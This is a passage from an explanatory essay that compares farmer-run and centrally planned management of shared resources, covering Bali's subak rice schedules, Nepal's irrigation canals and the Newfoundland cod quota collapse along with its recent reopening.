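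Lansing and de Vet replied that the plots in the leafhopper study were only 10 metres square, whereas a fallow in Bali covers one or more whole subaks. An insect that runs out of food in a plot 10 metres wide can move to the next one, so the experiment could not have detected the benefit Lansing claims. This reply is convincing for the leafhopper study but does not apply to the planthopper comparison, which used real paddies. The critics' evidence there is mixed. Sawada and colleagues, who studied real paddies in Central Java, thought outbreaks in synchronous areas probably began when winged adults flew in from staggered areas early in the season. If so, the remedy would be to synchronize over a larger area.

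There may also be an upper limit on the area over which synchronized planting controls pests. Lansing and de Vet cite 1996 research in Java by Settle and colleagues, who found that it worked over 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows. It worked poorly over thousands of hectares after long fallows, because predators recovered too late to contain the pests. Since the fallows also differed in length, it is hard to tell how much the area itself mattered. On the Petanu river, the subak with its own weir covers 100 hectares, which is just within the range that worked. The ten subaks downstream cover 350 hectares in total, which is between the two ranges, so the Javanese results don't show whether synchronized planting would control pests there.

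The most direct evidence is the biweekly insect counts that Lansing's team made in Balinese paddies in the 1990s. They found significantly fewer pests of every kind in subaks that practised a synchronized fallow. The field data on pest losses that Lansing and Miller cite are consistent with this. But nobody assigned subaks to one practice or the other, and a subak organized enough to synchronize may also have differed in how much it sprayed or how well it maintained its canals.

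The Lansing–Kremer simulation cannot settle whether spraying caused the pest outbreaks by killing the pests' predators. Lansing and Kremer supplied the rules for how pests breed and spread, and published descriptions of the model mention neither predators nor spraying. In the simulation, the temple schedules gave the best results with both native rice and the faster-growing Green Revolution varieties, which suggests that the seeds alone were not to blame.

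The recovery can't prove Lansing's explanation either. Harvests improved after farmers synchronized their planting again while keeping the new rice, as his explanation predicts. But Indonesia banned dozens of insecticides from rice fields in 1986, which would have let the pests' predators return at about the same time as the fallows. The accounts give no firm date for the farmers' return to synchronized planting. SES Library places the subaks' recovery of control in the 1990s, while the Bank's period of decline ends in 1985.

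On this evidence, the loss of synchronized planting and the pesticides probably both made the outbreaks worse. They could also have reinforced each other, since continuous cropping gave pests a constant food supply while spraying killed their natural enemies. Separating their effects would require harvest and spraying records from individual subaks, including some that kept their old schedules throughout.

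More broadly, Vayda objected to Lansing's method, accusing him of "confirmation bias" and of explaining a custom by its useful consequences. Farmers might have kept the schedule for ritual or to share water, and had fewer pests as a by-product. The meetings that Lansing's team videotaped are some evidence that subak heads did have pests in mind. But for anyone deciding whether to replace an arrangement, its effects matter more than its origin. If the temple schedules suppressed pests, scrapping them would bring the pests back, even if nobody had designed the schedules to control pests.

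### Kings and irrigation

Lansing holds that farmers and temples managed irrigation in the old Balinese kingdoms, and that the kings' part was mainly to collect taxes. Two scholars dispute this. In *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, one of them, Schulte Nordholt (2010), concludes from archives and long fieldwork in the former southern kingdom of Mengwi that large-scale irrigation there depended largely on the ruling dynasties.

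*Land Donations and the Gift of Water* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2011) adds evidence from palm-leaf manuscripts at the temple on Mount Batur and from colonial records. Kings sometimes founded subaks to bring new land under rice, and an 18th-century Balinese ruler of Lombok ordered peasants there to form them. When upstream farmers took too much water, the subaks below them often asked the king or his official to intervene, and the king set out in writing which subak could use the water, when and for what. In war, rulers diverted a river to wither an enemy's crops, or dammed it and then broke the dam to flood the land below. The Batur temple became one of Bali's largest landowners by cooperating with royal houses, and peasants had to give it part of their yearly surplus.

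Lansing and de Vet doubt that Bali's kings could have run an irrigation system. Robert van Eck, a missionary who lived in Bali from 1866 to 1875, described small kingdoms with shifting borders that fought constantly. He recorded their farm taxes but did not mention kings playing any part in irrigation in the south, and he saw ordinary people digging and restoring canals in a district ruined by war. An inscription from 1072 also describes a subak with fields in at least 18 communities, so irrigators had organized on a large scale centuries before the kingdoms van Eck saw.

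Neither side's evidence is conclusive. A missionary might have missed what royal officials did. The inscription of 1072 records a royal order to remeasure the subak's fields, so a king was already involved. Hauser-Schäublin objects, with some justification, that Lansing and de Vet reject chronicles as historical evidence but rely on a poem. But the manuscripts she uses are mostly undated, and she notes that copyists could alter their political content when power changed hands. She also grants Lansing the important point that rank did not determine who got water within a subak, and that the rules kept rich landowners from taking more than their poorer neighbours.

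If Hauser-Schäublin and Schulte Nordholt are right, Bali is not an example of order that arose without authority. Farmers would have chosen their planting dates under rulers who built large works and settled disputes between subaks. Lansing and Miller found that the social ties behind cooperation are usually missing at that level. The temple's tribute also complicates the claim that the old system worked well, because a system can last for centuries while peasants pay heavily for it.

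The argument about displacement would still hold, because farmers were running the system that planners overrode in the 1970s, whoever had founded it. The Dutch abolished the kingdoms in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, so by then farmers had been scheduling their planting without kings for more than half a century. District irrigation officials remained, but subak leaders told Lansing and de Vet that they merely try to remember to notify the officials of changes.

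The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich raised a related objection to the Lansing–Kremer simulation in 1999. He argued that because it leaves out kings, colonial officials, taxes and the Indonesian state, it makes an institution with a political history look like a product of nature. The objection is sound when the simulation is used as history. The model produces clusters that resemble the temple groups, but because it leaves out kings, it cannot show that kings played no part in forming the real groups. The objection is weaker against the simulation's comparison of planting schedules, because pests and water shortages would affect a harvest the same way whoever chose the planting date.

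### The subaks today

The subaks survived the Green Revolution, and their main troubles now come from tourism and the price of land. SES Library's case file, updated in November 2025, describes farmers struggling with expensive inputs, high land taxes and scarce water. Developers offer them good money, and even some subak heads have sold. Researchers estimated in 2014 that Bali was losing about 1,000 hectares of rice land a year. Young people are also less interested in farming.

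Hotels compete with the fields for water, and farmers complain that nobody monitors how much the hotels take. *Socioeconomic Review of wet-rice farming in Munduk Gerih*, written before 2025, attributes 65% of Bali's water use to tourism. By 2012 researchers were reporting falling groundwater, sinking land and salt water seeping inland. Clearing forest to build in the upper watersheds may cause both water shortages and floods that destroy weirs and canals.

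No optimizer caused this, and no authority has ordered farmers to sell. Each sale may suit both parties, but the result still resembles a bypass because every farmer who leaves makes farming harder for those who stay. Organic fertilizer, for example, is cheap to produce only when enough farmers take part. As water grows scarcer, the remaining farmers have more reason to sell too.

In 2012 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, listed a landscape that includes 20 subaks as a World Heritage Site. The listing has helped in some ways. It brought money and training, including lessons in drawing irrigation maps that help subak leaders explain problems to officials. *Empowering Bali’s subaks to manage their World Heritage Site* (Daniel, 2015) describes work by the Stockholm Environment Institute to give those leaders a voice in running the site. The assembly set up to govern the site gave seats to subak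 heads but left out the temple priests. The listing also attracts visitors, some of whom damage the narrow banks between the paddies, and UNESCO's 2023 reporting still recorded farmers selling land for development. UNESCO has recommended plans to control land use across whole catchments and impact assessments for tourist buildings, and it could withdraw the listing if the conflicts over land and water continue.

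## Farmer-run and agency-run canals in Nepal

Researchers can't rerun Bali's history without the planners, but they can compare the many canals in Nepal that farmers run with those that government agencies run. Regmi (2008) reports in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* that the farmers' canals contribute three times as much to irrigated agriculture as the agencies' canals.

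In her 2002 keynote speech, *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed Systems*, Ostrom describes how she and her colleagues began this comparison in 1989. They first converted 135 written case studies into a common format, then visited 80 canals to fill gaps and check the records. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which funded the visits, worried that farmers' canals might do better simply because they were smaller, so the team added larger farmer-run canals and smaller agency-run ones. The data eventually covered 231 systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by agencies.

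The team used three measures:

- Upkeep is how well people maintain the weir and canals, given the type of structure.
- Technical efficiency is the share of the water entering the canal that reaches the tail end, where the last farmers on the canal have their fields.
- Cropping intensity is how fully farmers use their land over the year, so a field that yields two crops counts twice.

Farmer-run systems did better on average on all three. The gap was widest at the tail end of the canals, where 53% of farmer-run systems delivered adequate water predictably, compared with 11% of agency-run systems. Wai Fung Lam, a political scientist who worked with Ostrom, analysed the data separately in 1998, using combined scores for farm output, water delivery and physical condition. Regmi reports that farmer-run systems scored significantly higher on each, and that farmers in them broke fewer rules and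 trusted one another nearly twice as much. However, Ostrom warned that some farmer-run systems had failed completely.

The agencies had better equipment, including steel gates and cement-lined canals. Yet systems with permanent headworks (a concrete and steel weir and intake) performed worse than systems without them. But fully lined canals were associated with high performance, so the problem was specific to the weir.

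### Why a temporary weir helps farmers downstream

Ostrom explains the result by who needs whose labour:

1. Floods wash out a weir made of earth, stones and branches, so farmers must keep rebuilding it.
2. The farmers nearest the weir cannot supply enough labour on their own.
3. They need the farmers downstream, who have little reason to come unless they get water.
4. At a yearly meeting, the two groups settle who will work and who will get water.
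5. A permanent weir removes most of the work, so the upstream farmers no longer need help.
6. They soak their own fields before letting any water pass, and in the dry seasons little reaches the tail end.

Farmers can put a lot of labor into maintaining a canal. SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System* (2025) describes a 300-year-old canal in the hills of Palpa district that serves about 155 households. Before each monsoon, these households spend 1,500 to 2,500 person-days rebuilding the weir and repairing the canal within 10 to 12 days, which is roughly one worker per household per day. Repairs can continue after planting. SES Library's *Char Hazar Irrigation System* reports that farmers on another canal have gone out between five and fifteen times in a rice season to mend the intake and dam.

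In an invented example of the bargain, two equal groups of farmers share a canal that carries 100 units of water. Building the weir takes 100 days of work a year, and neither group can spare more than 60. If they build it, each group works 50 days. A day's work is worth half a sack of rice to a farmer. Each group's first 50 units of water yield two sacks per unit, and the next 20 yield half a sack per unit. A group that relies on rain alone harvests 50 sacks.

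Suppose the upstream group plans to take 70 units. The downstream group would harvest 60 sacks from the remaining 30 units. After deducting 25 sacks for its labour, it would have 35, fewer than the 50 it would get by staying at home and relying on rain. The weir can't be built without its labour, so the upstream group would also fall back to 50 sacks. To get the weir built, the upstream group has to offer the downstream group at least 37.5 units.

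A permanent weir needs only 10 days of work a year, which the upstream group can do alone.

| Arrangement | Total harvest | Upstream, after labour | Downstream, after labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Temporary weir, equal shares of water | 200 | 75 | 75 |
| Permanent weir, upstream group takes 70 units | 170 | 105 | 60 |
| Permanent weir, equal shares of water and work | 200 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

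With these numbers, the permanent weir saves labour worth 45 sacks but cuts the harvest by 30 if the upstream group stops sharing. In that case, the two groups together gain 15 sacks, but the downstream group still loses. An optimizer that minimized labour would choose the permanent weir and count the yearly rebuilding only as waste, because its objective would leave out the bargaining that the rebuilding makes necessary.

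The last row is best for the two groups together, but the upstream group would rather take 70 units. Sharing is worth 37.5 sacks to the downstream group, so both groups would gain if it paid the upstream group between 7.5 and 37.5 sacks to share. A water fee spent on the canal could serve a similar purpose. Ostrom notes that Nepal's agencies did not collect fees consistently or spend them on the canals they came from, so downstream farmers had no payment to withhold either.

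The upstream group's need for labour does not guarantee fair shares. In the example, the group could keep 62.5 units and still get its weir. It could also take back the promised water once the weir was up, as an upstream farmer in Bali could after the downstream crop was planted. Frequent repairs, like those at Char Hazar, make breaking the promise riskier because the downstream farmers can refuse to help with the next repair.

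Lining a canal, by contrast, stops leaks, so more water reaches the tail end. Ostrom blamed projects that improved the structures without regard to who held rights to the water or how the farmers organized themselves, and therefore did not conclude that mud dams are always better than concrete.

### Two projects that weakened farmers' organizations

The Chiregad project in Dang district, funded by the American aid agency USAID, replaced five farmer-run canals with a single system that had permanent headworks and cement-lined channels. Regmi, drawing on Ostrom and on a report by Hilton, recounts that the old canals had supplied enough water to all five villages in the area. The Department of Irrigation did not find out how the existing associations worked, and it appointed a new users' committee that included none of the five canals' water managers. Afterwards only three of the five villages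 received water consistently. The new committee did not function, and the project had weakened the older associations.

At Chiregad, a government department overrode the farmers' system by replacing their managers with its own appointees. Water delivery worsened despite the lined channels, so lining alone does not guarantee good delivery. A difference in location cannot explain the result, because the same villages had done better under the old arrangement.

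Elsewhere, the effect of a permanent weir can be closer to a bypass. Upstream farmers stop bargaining because they can get their water without it, even though nobody orders them to stop. As with the French canal that lost its daily slots, this harms the farmers at the far end, who did not choose it.

According to Regmi, agencies also struggle because their officials have small budgets and little incentive to build long relationships with farmers, so they tend to set one simple rule for a whole system and often fail to enforce it. Farmers who need water at times the rule doesn't allow break it, and people breach the canals in the conflicts that follow.

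Consulting farmers does not always prevent these problems. Thapa's *Farmer Participation in Rajapur Irrigation Rehabilitation Project* describes an attempt, financed by the Asian Development Bank, to unify six farmer-run systems in western Nepal. Farmers had a majority on the project's management committee, and officials changed the design in response to what the farmers knew. But the farmers worked through a new central committee, even though each system already had officers for the village, the branch canal and the main intake. The new committee was active during planning, then went several years without meeting. The older officers lost influence, and farmers began going to the project office with disputes they had once settled themselves. One dispute between two villages went to the district administration and the police.

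Thapa blames the government only in part, because farmers' representatives sometimes made unjustified demands and party politics divided the central committee. Still, the Rajapur case suggests that project staff can listen carefully to farmers' advice about structures and yet displace the organization that would have to run them.

### Helping farmers improve their own canals

A project in Sindhupalchok, a hill district northeast of Kathmandu, left farmers in charge of the canals. The Water and Energy Commission Secretariat, a government body, began it in 1985 with an international irrigation institute and money from the Ford Foundation. *From Design Principles to Principles of Design* (Ratajczyk, 2018) reconstructs how the project worked.

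The team first made an inventory of 119 farmer-run canals in the Indrawati river valley. It then identified 23 that were at least two kilometres long, had water to spare, needed repairs and could serve more land or support more crops. The farmers on each canal decided together whether to take part, which required accepting new members, and 19 groups agreed.

The farmers listed the repairs they wanted and helped set priorities. Work that was essential for expansion but too difficult for them to do alone came first, and work they could manage with their own skills and materials came last. Each canal had a fixed budget. If the farmers saved money by working efficiently, accepting lower wages or donating labour, they could spend it on the next items on their list. They also had to elect a management committee, visit well-run canals to learn from the farmers there, and write their own rules for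 upkeep.

Researchers surveyed the canals once before the project and again in 1991 and 1999. Lam and Ostrom analysed these surveys in 2010 and found that most canals had improved soon after the work, but in many the gains later faded. Better structures were not enough to keep water reaching the tail end. Canals were more likely to keep their gains if their farmers also had steady leaders, maintained the canal together and backed their rules with fines.

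The pattern fits Ostrom's explanation, because a repair that saves labour may also weaken farmers' reasons to cooperate. But ordinary wear on the new structures could have caused the same decline. The project had no comparison group, and it selected canals with room to improve and farmers willing to join, so some of the early gains might have come without it. Ratajczyk also found that only 29 of the more than 500 items in the database had complete answers for all 19 canals in all three surveys.

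Ratajczyk's team visited 17 of the canals in late 2016, about 18 months after two large earthquakes. The farmers were used to repairing flood damage every year, largely without help, but they could not get enough equipment and materials to repair the earthquake damage. The canals were working at 60% or less of their earlier productivity. One of the 19 systems had failed altogether, which people blamed on Nepal's civil war.

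### Whether management explains the difference

Farmer-run and agency-run canals may perform differently for reasons unrelated to who manages them. For example, if agencies took on the most difficult sites, their canals would perform worse under any management. Ostrom reports that farmer-run systems still did better after she and her colleagues controlled for size, slope and other physical characteristics. That answers Ambler's worry about size, but statistical controls can account only for measured differences.

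Regmi's research on farmer-run canals in Chitwan district shows how much a canal's performance depends on its river. The district's east-west rivers are gentle and flow all year, while its north-south rivers are steep and seasonal and often change course. Canals on the east-west rivers drew water for more months, were in better repair and supported more crops, but farmers on the north-south rivers followed their rules more closely. A canal can perform badly despite good management, so a comparison that ignores differences between rivers could wrongly credit or blame the people who run the canals.

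Another weakness is that Ostrom's team used existing case studies instead of a random sample. Researchers were probably less likely to study canals that farmers had abandoned, which would make farmer management look better than it is. The agency side of the comparison is also small, since 11% of 48 systems is about five. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 53% and 11%, but biased selection could account for part of it.

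The selection would have to be very lopsided to explain the whole difference, since the agencies had better equipment. There is good evidence that agencies in Nepal, as they actually operated, were worse at getting water to the tail end. The evidence that an agency-run canal would improve if officials handed it to its users is much weaker. Regmi describes disappointing transfers in which officials set up weak associations to secure farmers' cooperation, and farmers who doubted the arrangement did not put time into it.

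### Who farmer-run canals leave out

Bargaining over labour protects people whose work the others need, but does little for anyone else. At Argali, the right to water and the duty to work both depend on owning land in the irrigated area. SES Library reports that this has historically excluded low-caste households, which owned no such land, and that poor and low-caste people find it nearly impossible to get water for the monsoon rice crop. Farmers who use water draining from the members' fields have no vote, and the committee chair inherits the post. No one can claim water during the rice season for a field without a monsoon allocation, even if water could easily reach it.

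Argali performs well by Ostrom's measures, because its members maintain the canal and water reaches the tail end. Those measures are themselves a narrow objective, because they cover only how well a canal serves the fields it already waters. But an agency that took over Argali would not automatically correct the unfairness. Landless families would still have no fields to irrigate, and farmers at the tail end, who do have a vote at Argali, tend to get less water under agencies.

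Women in western Nepal are often not invited to meetings of the formal water users' associations, according to Fanaian, KC and Kaini (2025), in *Irrigation management in Nepal*. Migration is making this exclusion more harmful, since many of the men who used to do the canal work have left. The study *Rural out-migration and water governance* surveyed 377 households in ten villages in the far west in 2021. About 61% had at least one member who had migrated in the previous five years, and 83% of the migrants were men. SLU's *Migration and marginal voices reshape irrigation management in Nepal* (2026) describes research suggesting that giving marginalized groups a larger role could help revive canals that are short of labour.

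Women may gain influence as men leave, depending on how farmers replace the men's labour. If the committee needs women to rebuild the weir, they should have more bargaining power, by Ostrom's reasoning. But farmers on some canals can pay money instead of working, and Ratajczyk lists a shift to cash as one way farmers cope with migration. If upstream farmers can hire labourers, they no longer need their downstream neighbours' labour, and cash could then weaken the bargain between them much as a permanent weir does.

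### Combining farmer management with outside help

Outside help can still be valuable. Nepal's Department of Water Resources and Irrigation argues for permanent works in Dang, the district of the Chiregad project, because farmers there face great hardship whenever floods destroy their temporary weirs, and repairs are beyond their means. At Argali, a government department reinforced part of the farmers' intake with cement, but the farmers still rebuild the weir each year and run the canal themselves.

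The longest follow-up so far favours this combination. In *Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons*, Frey and Pokharel (2026) compared the original records for 218 Nepali irrigation systems with a 2013 survey, conducted 16 to 37 years later. Despite a civil war and mass migration, 88% of the systems were still in use.

| Systems with | First record | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough water at the tail end | 40% | 69% |
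| Fair sharing at the tail end | 72% | 68% |
| A deteriorating canal | 32% | 71% |
| Deteriorating headworks | 28% | 56% |

More systems were delivering enough water to the tail end of the canal even as their structures decayed, so a canal's condition is a poor guide to how well it serves its users. Frey and Pokharel then tested which features in the early records best predicted how the systems fared decades later. Farmer-run systems did best when they had outside assistance and a leader who was also a user. The strongest predictor of survival was whether users thought the rules were fair, followed by outside assistance and having somewhere to exchange information about the canal. Frey and Pokharel do not claim that these associations are causal. Agencies may, for instance, have preferred to help canals that already looked likely to last.

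The government modernized two large irrigation schemes in western Nepal, Babai and Rani Jamara Kulariya, by rebuilding old farmer-run canals and setting up formal water users' associations, but village heads kept a role. The Tharu, an indigenous people of the region, elect these heads, called Badghar. Fanaian and colleagues explain that the association deals with the government, allocates water and maintains the canals, while the Badghar settle disputes, collect charges and tell farmers when water will come. Farmers tend to trust the Badghar more than the association's leaders when water is scarce, and the Badghar usually resolve disputes faster. Women are also more likely to know what the Badghar do, and villages have recently elected some women to the post.

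The hybrid is not secure. No formal rule defines how the Badghar relate to the association, and some of them have no seat in it. Fanaian and colleagues see the Badghar's authority eroding as formal procedures spread. One of the three researchers wrote as a senior official in the department responsible for irrigation, which might encourage a favourable view of the modernization.

*Integrated assessment of irrigation and agriculture management challenges in Nepal*, a separate study of the same two schemes and a third, is less encouraging. It found the most serious problems at Babai, followed by Rani Jamara Kulariya, and identified friction between the users' associations and the government's irrigation offices as a key barrier to farm production. Part of the cause was a water shortage, since both rivers run too low to irrigate all year. Keeping the village heads may help farmers share the available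 water, but it does not increase the supply.

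## Fisheries: Newfoundland cod, Bahia's estuaries and Maine lobster

Farmers on a canal can see roughly how much water they have to share, but fishers can't see how many fish are left in the sea, so someone has to estimate the stock before deciding how much to catch. Off Newfoundland, a government department got the estimate badly wrong while inshore fishers warned that the cod were in trouble, and the fishery closed in 1992. This is more an example of officials ignoring local knowledge than of officials destroying local coordination. In Bahia, Brazil, and in Maine, fishers had divided the water among themselves. Government action helped break up the arrangement in Bahia and gave the one in Maine some legal backing.

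### How Canada set the cod quota

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Foreign factory trawlers fished them so heavily in the 1960s that the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply. An international commission set quotas, but they were too high to limit the catch. In 1973 the commission allowed 665,500 tonnes and the fleets landed 354,500. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and its fisheries department set out to rebuild the stock.

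The department set each year's quota in four steps:

1. Scientists estimated the weight of cod aged four and over, which were old enough to catch.
2. They multiplied it by a target share.
3. An advisory committee recommended the resulting tonnage to the fisheries minister.
4. The minister weighed jobs and politics, set the quota and divided it between inshore and offshore fleets.

The target, called F0.1, was the level of fishing at which one more boat would add only a tenth as much to the total catch as the first boat had. McGuire (1997), in *The Last Northern Cod*, puts it at roughly 18% of the exploitable cod a year. Finlayson (1991), in *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis*, a study based on interviews with the department's scientists, puts it at about 20%. The two figures probably express the same target in different units. Fisheries scientists measure fishing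 as a continuous rate, and a rate of 0.20 removes 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, of the fish in a year if nothing else kills them.

The department chose this target because it was stricter than the commission's and seemed to leave room for error, but it may still have been too high. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, count northern cod among the least productive of the major cod stocks and think a harvest of about 10% a year is likely to be sustainable.

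The larger error was in the first step, reconstructing the stock. For the cod born in a given year, scientists added the number caught to an estimate of how many had died naturally. That sum is complete only when all the fish born that year are dead, so for recent years the scientists had to assume how hard the fleet was fishing. A lower assumption gave a higher estimate of the fish still in the sea. The assumption stopped mattering much after about five more years of data, but the minister needed a quota every year.

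Biologists at Memorial University in St. John's compared the department's successive estimates in 1986, and Finlayson reproduces their figures.

| Year | First estimate of the stock, in tonnes | Estimate made in 1986 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,207,000 | 735,300 | 39% |
| 1981 | 1,368,400 | 824,300 | 40% |
| 1983 | 1,553,100 | 1,097,000 | 29% |

Finlayson came across no northern cod estimate that the department later raised, although ordinary error would have produced some revisions in each direction. He blames a shared commitment to the idea that the stock was recovering. Canada had promised a recovery when it argued for the 200-mile limit. A fisheries scientist at a conference in St. John's also described the pressure to produce a figure, saying that "'I don't know' simply isn't an acceptable answer."

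### Why trawlers kept catching fish

The scientists had two ways to check their assumption about recent fishing. Research vessels trawled the same waters every year, and the commercial trawlers reported how much they caught for a given amount of effort. In the late 1980s, according to McGuire, the surveys suggested that the stock had grown very little since 1978, while the trawlers' catch rates suggested that it had tripled. The scientists essentially averaged the two estimates.

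Neis, Felt and colleagues (1996), in *Northern Cod Stock Assessment*, give the standard formula that connects catches to the stock:

C = qVB

A fleet's annual catch is C = qVB, where V is the number of vessels, B the weight of the stock and q the efficiency of each vessel. The catch per vessel is therefore qB, so a trawler's catch rises and falls in proportion to the stock as long as q stays the same. If q doubles and nobody notices, the stock seems to be twice its real size.

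McGuire gives three reasons why q rose. Companies fitted their trawlers with better fish-finding equipment, and skippers learned the grounds that foreign fleets had previously worked. The cod also seem to have gathered more closely together as their numbers fell, so a skipper who found them could still fill a net. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* supports the third explanation. In the trawl tows it examines, the proportion that brought up more than 500 kilograms of cod stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, then dropped to zero.

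A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the catch rate varies as the stock to the power 0.3, an illustrative value that nobody measured for northern cod. If the stock falls by 80%, the catch rate falls by only 38%, to 0.2^0.3, or 0.62, of its old level. The table assumes that 20 units remain from a stock of 100 and applies the 18% target to three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Estimated stock | Quota | Share of the real stock caught |
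|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate survey | 20 | 3.6 | 18% |
| Average of survey and catch rate | 41 | 7.4 | 37% |
| Catch rate alone | 62 | 11.1 | 56% |

Averaging the two conflicting sources doubles the fishing here, even though it seems like a fair way to settle the disagreement. The real excess was similar. McGuire cites later work by two of the department's scientists, Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers, who calculated that fishing mortality was about twice the target from 1978 to 1983 and three times from 1984 to 1989.

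The department's objective was not especially narrow, since it wanted the stock to grow. As in Bali, the planners failed by their own measure.

### What inshore fishers reported

Inshore fishers worked from small boats, and many set traps in summer, when cod followed capelin, a small fish, towards the coast. Inshore landings recovered at first under Canadian control and reached 113,000 tonnes in 1982. They then fell every year, to 72,000 tonnes in 1986, although the trawlers were landing more. Inshore fishers also complained that unusually many of the cod in their nets were small.

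David Hearn, who fished from Petty Harbour, recalled that his crew had gone from one trap to four and needed twice as many fish to make up the same weight. Neis and colleagues found the same pattern when they interviewed 56 fishers in 1995. Among 32 of them, the number of gillnets almost doubled during the 1980s and the number of traps rose by about a third. Their catches showed no clear trend, so landings alone would not have revealed the increase in fishing effort.

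These interviews took place after the closure, so hindsight may have sharpened people's memories. Finlayson's study is better evidence that the warnings came in time, because he finished it in May 1991, more than a year before the closure. He traces the argument as follows:

- In 1983 the department answered the fishers' complaints with a pamphlet that put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. It attributed poor inshore catches to such things as the weather and the movements of the fish.
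- In 1986 an association of inshore fishers hired the Memorial biologists, who concluded that the fleets were catching far more than the target share. The department dismissed their report as superficial and biased.
- In 1987 the minister appointed a group of outside scientists. They put fishing mortality for 1986 at 0.40, where the department had put it at 0.21, but their summary still described the stock as growing slowly.
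- In 1989 the department revised its model and found that it might have overestimated the cod by as much as a factor of two.

The department had practical reasons for relying on the trawlers. A few dozen similar ships supplied plentiful data at no cost, whereas thousands of inshore boats worked from hundreds of communities with different kinds of traps, lines and nets. The department also had some contempt for what inshore fishers knew. Edward Sandeman, who had directed its science branch in Newfoundland, told Finlayson that "the inshore fisherman has very little to contribute" to the basic problems of estimating a stock. Jake Rice, who led the cod research, replied to Finlayson that scientists thought the fishers' knowledge valid but not "tractable to our tools". Hayek described the same difficulty with compiling statistics.

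Listening to inshore fishers would not have settled the question, however. Rice pointed out in 1990 that inshore catches had been climbing again and that forecasts for that year were the best in two decades. The fishery closed two years later. Neis and colleagues suggest that inshore catches rose partly because fishers had moved their gear into shallower water where cod were still plentiful. If so, inshore catches could mislead for much the same reason as trawler catches.

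Fishers can also overestimate a stock. In the Gulf of Maine, cod became easier to catch and fishers concluded that the stock was abundant, but scientists found in 2011 that it had not grown as expected. The Fish Site describes research by US government scientists showing how both observations could be accurate. Newfoundland's inshore fishers were therefore more useful as a source on the size of the fish and how much gear it took to catch them than on whether the fishing was good.

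Scientists now use some of this information. Their current assessment includes an inshore survey that began in 1995, and five people from the fishers' union took part in the 2026 review.

### Whether the quotas destroyed local coordination

Newfoundland's inshore fishers coordinated with one another, and in some places they drew lots for the best trap sites. Henry Lear, a fisherman's son who became one of the department's biologists, told Finlayson about unwritten rules for setting gear. Fishers laid their nets parallel to the underwater slope, and some grounds had room for only a few crews. A newcomer who set five nets across the slope could spoil the ground for everybody.

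Lear thought these rules had weakened in the 1950s and 1960s, when people left to work in Toronto and came back without having learned them. That was before the department began setting quotas under the 200-mile limit. The quotas did not forbid fishers from drawing lots or agreeing where to put their nets.

The local rules probably could not have protected the stock either. The sociologists Ralph Matthews and John Phyne claimed in 1988 that drawing lots for trap sites prevented overfishing, but McGuire objects that they did not demonstrate this. A draw decides who fishes at each site, and it limits the total catch only if there are few sites and nobody can open new ones. In the 1980s fishers opened new sites with a "Japanese" trap that worked over rough ground and had a finer mesh. Rice argued that traps had always caught mostly cod too young to breed. Even if every inshore fisher had obeyed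 the local rules, those rules could not have controlled the trawlers that caught the same fish offshore in winter.

### The closure and its causes

Canada closed the cod fishery in July 1992, affecting about 40,000 fishers and fish-plant workers in Atlantic Canada. By then the stock had fallen an estimated 99% in thirty years, according to *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*.

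Researchers agree that decades of overfishing weakened the Newfoundland cod stock, but they disagree about what caused its final collapse. Hutchings and Myers argued that boats had fished out one local population after another, starting in the north. The study of trawl tows likewise names excessive fishing as the only significant cause.

Rose and colleagues argue that very cold water and a decline in capelin also drove the remaining cod south, where Canadian and foreign fleets could catch them more easily. They found that cod disappeared even from places where nobody was fishing. Cod caught in the south in the early 1990s had the antifreeze proteins and number of vertebrae typical of northern fish, and cod there were four times as dense as in the 1980s. This evidence for a southward move is fairly convincing, but it does not clear the department, because the move would have made an excessive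 quota more dangerous.

Many cod may also have died without being caught. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, enough on its own to kill 92% of them in a year. Unreported catches can inflate such estimates, although the model used here is meant to allow for them. The most likely explanation is that overfishing left a small, concentrated stock just as conditions in the sea became worse for cod.

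### The stock since 2024

Fisheries and Oceans Canada reopened the commercial Northern cod fishery in 2024. It raised the quota from 18,000 tonnes that year to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Inshore boats receive 70% of the 2026 quota under the department's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*.

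The department's scientists estimate that there were 542,000 tonnes of breeding-age cod at the start of 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. They give a 70% probability that the stock is in the Healthy Zone. They acknowledge that they have lowered the thresholds for a healthy stock over successive assessments, which accounts for part of the improvement in its status.

The scientists' sources of data disagree again. Fishers have been returning fewer tags from marked cod than the scientists expected, and the tags imply lighter fishing than the catches and surveys do. This time the scientists left out the tagging data from 2020 onwards while they look for the cause, instead of averaging the conflicting evidence. Leaving it out made the estimates more stable.

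Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, opposed the latest increase. It wanted the total catch from all sources held at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer, and noted that nobody fully monitors recreational fishing, which may take thousands of tonnes a year. It expects the total catch to rise by about 55%. In one of the department's scenarios, a slightly smaller catch of 64,301 tonnes a year gives the stock a 44% chance of shrinking by 2029, compared with 36% at the 2025 level. Fishing is still far lighter than in the 1980s, so the new quota carries a modest risk by comparison.

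### Nylon nets in Bahia

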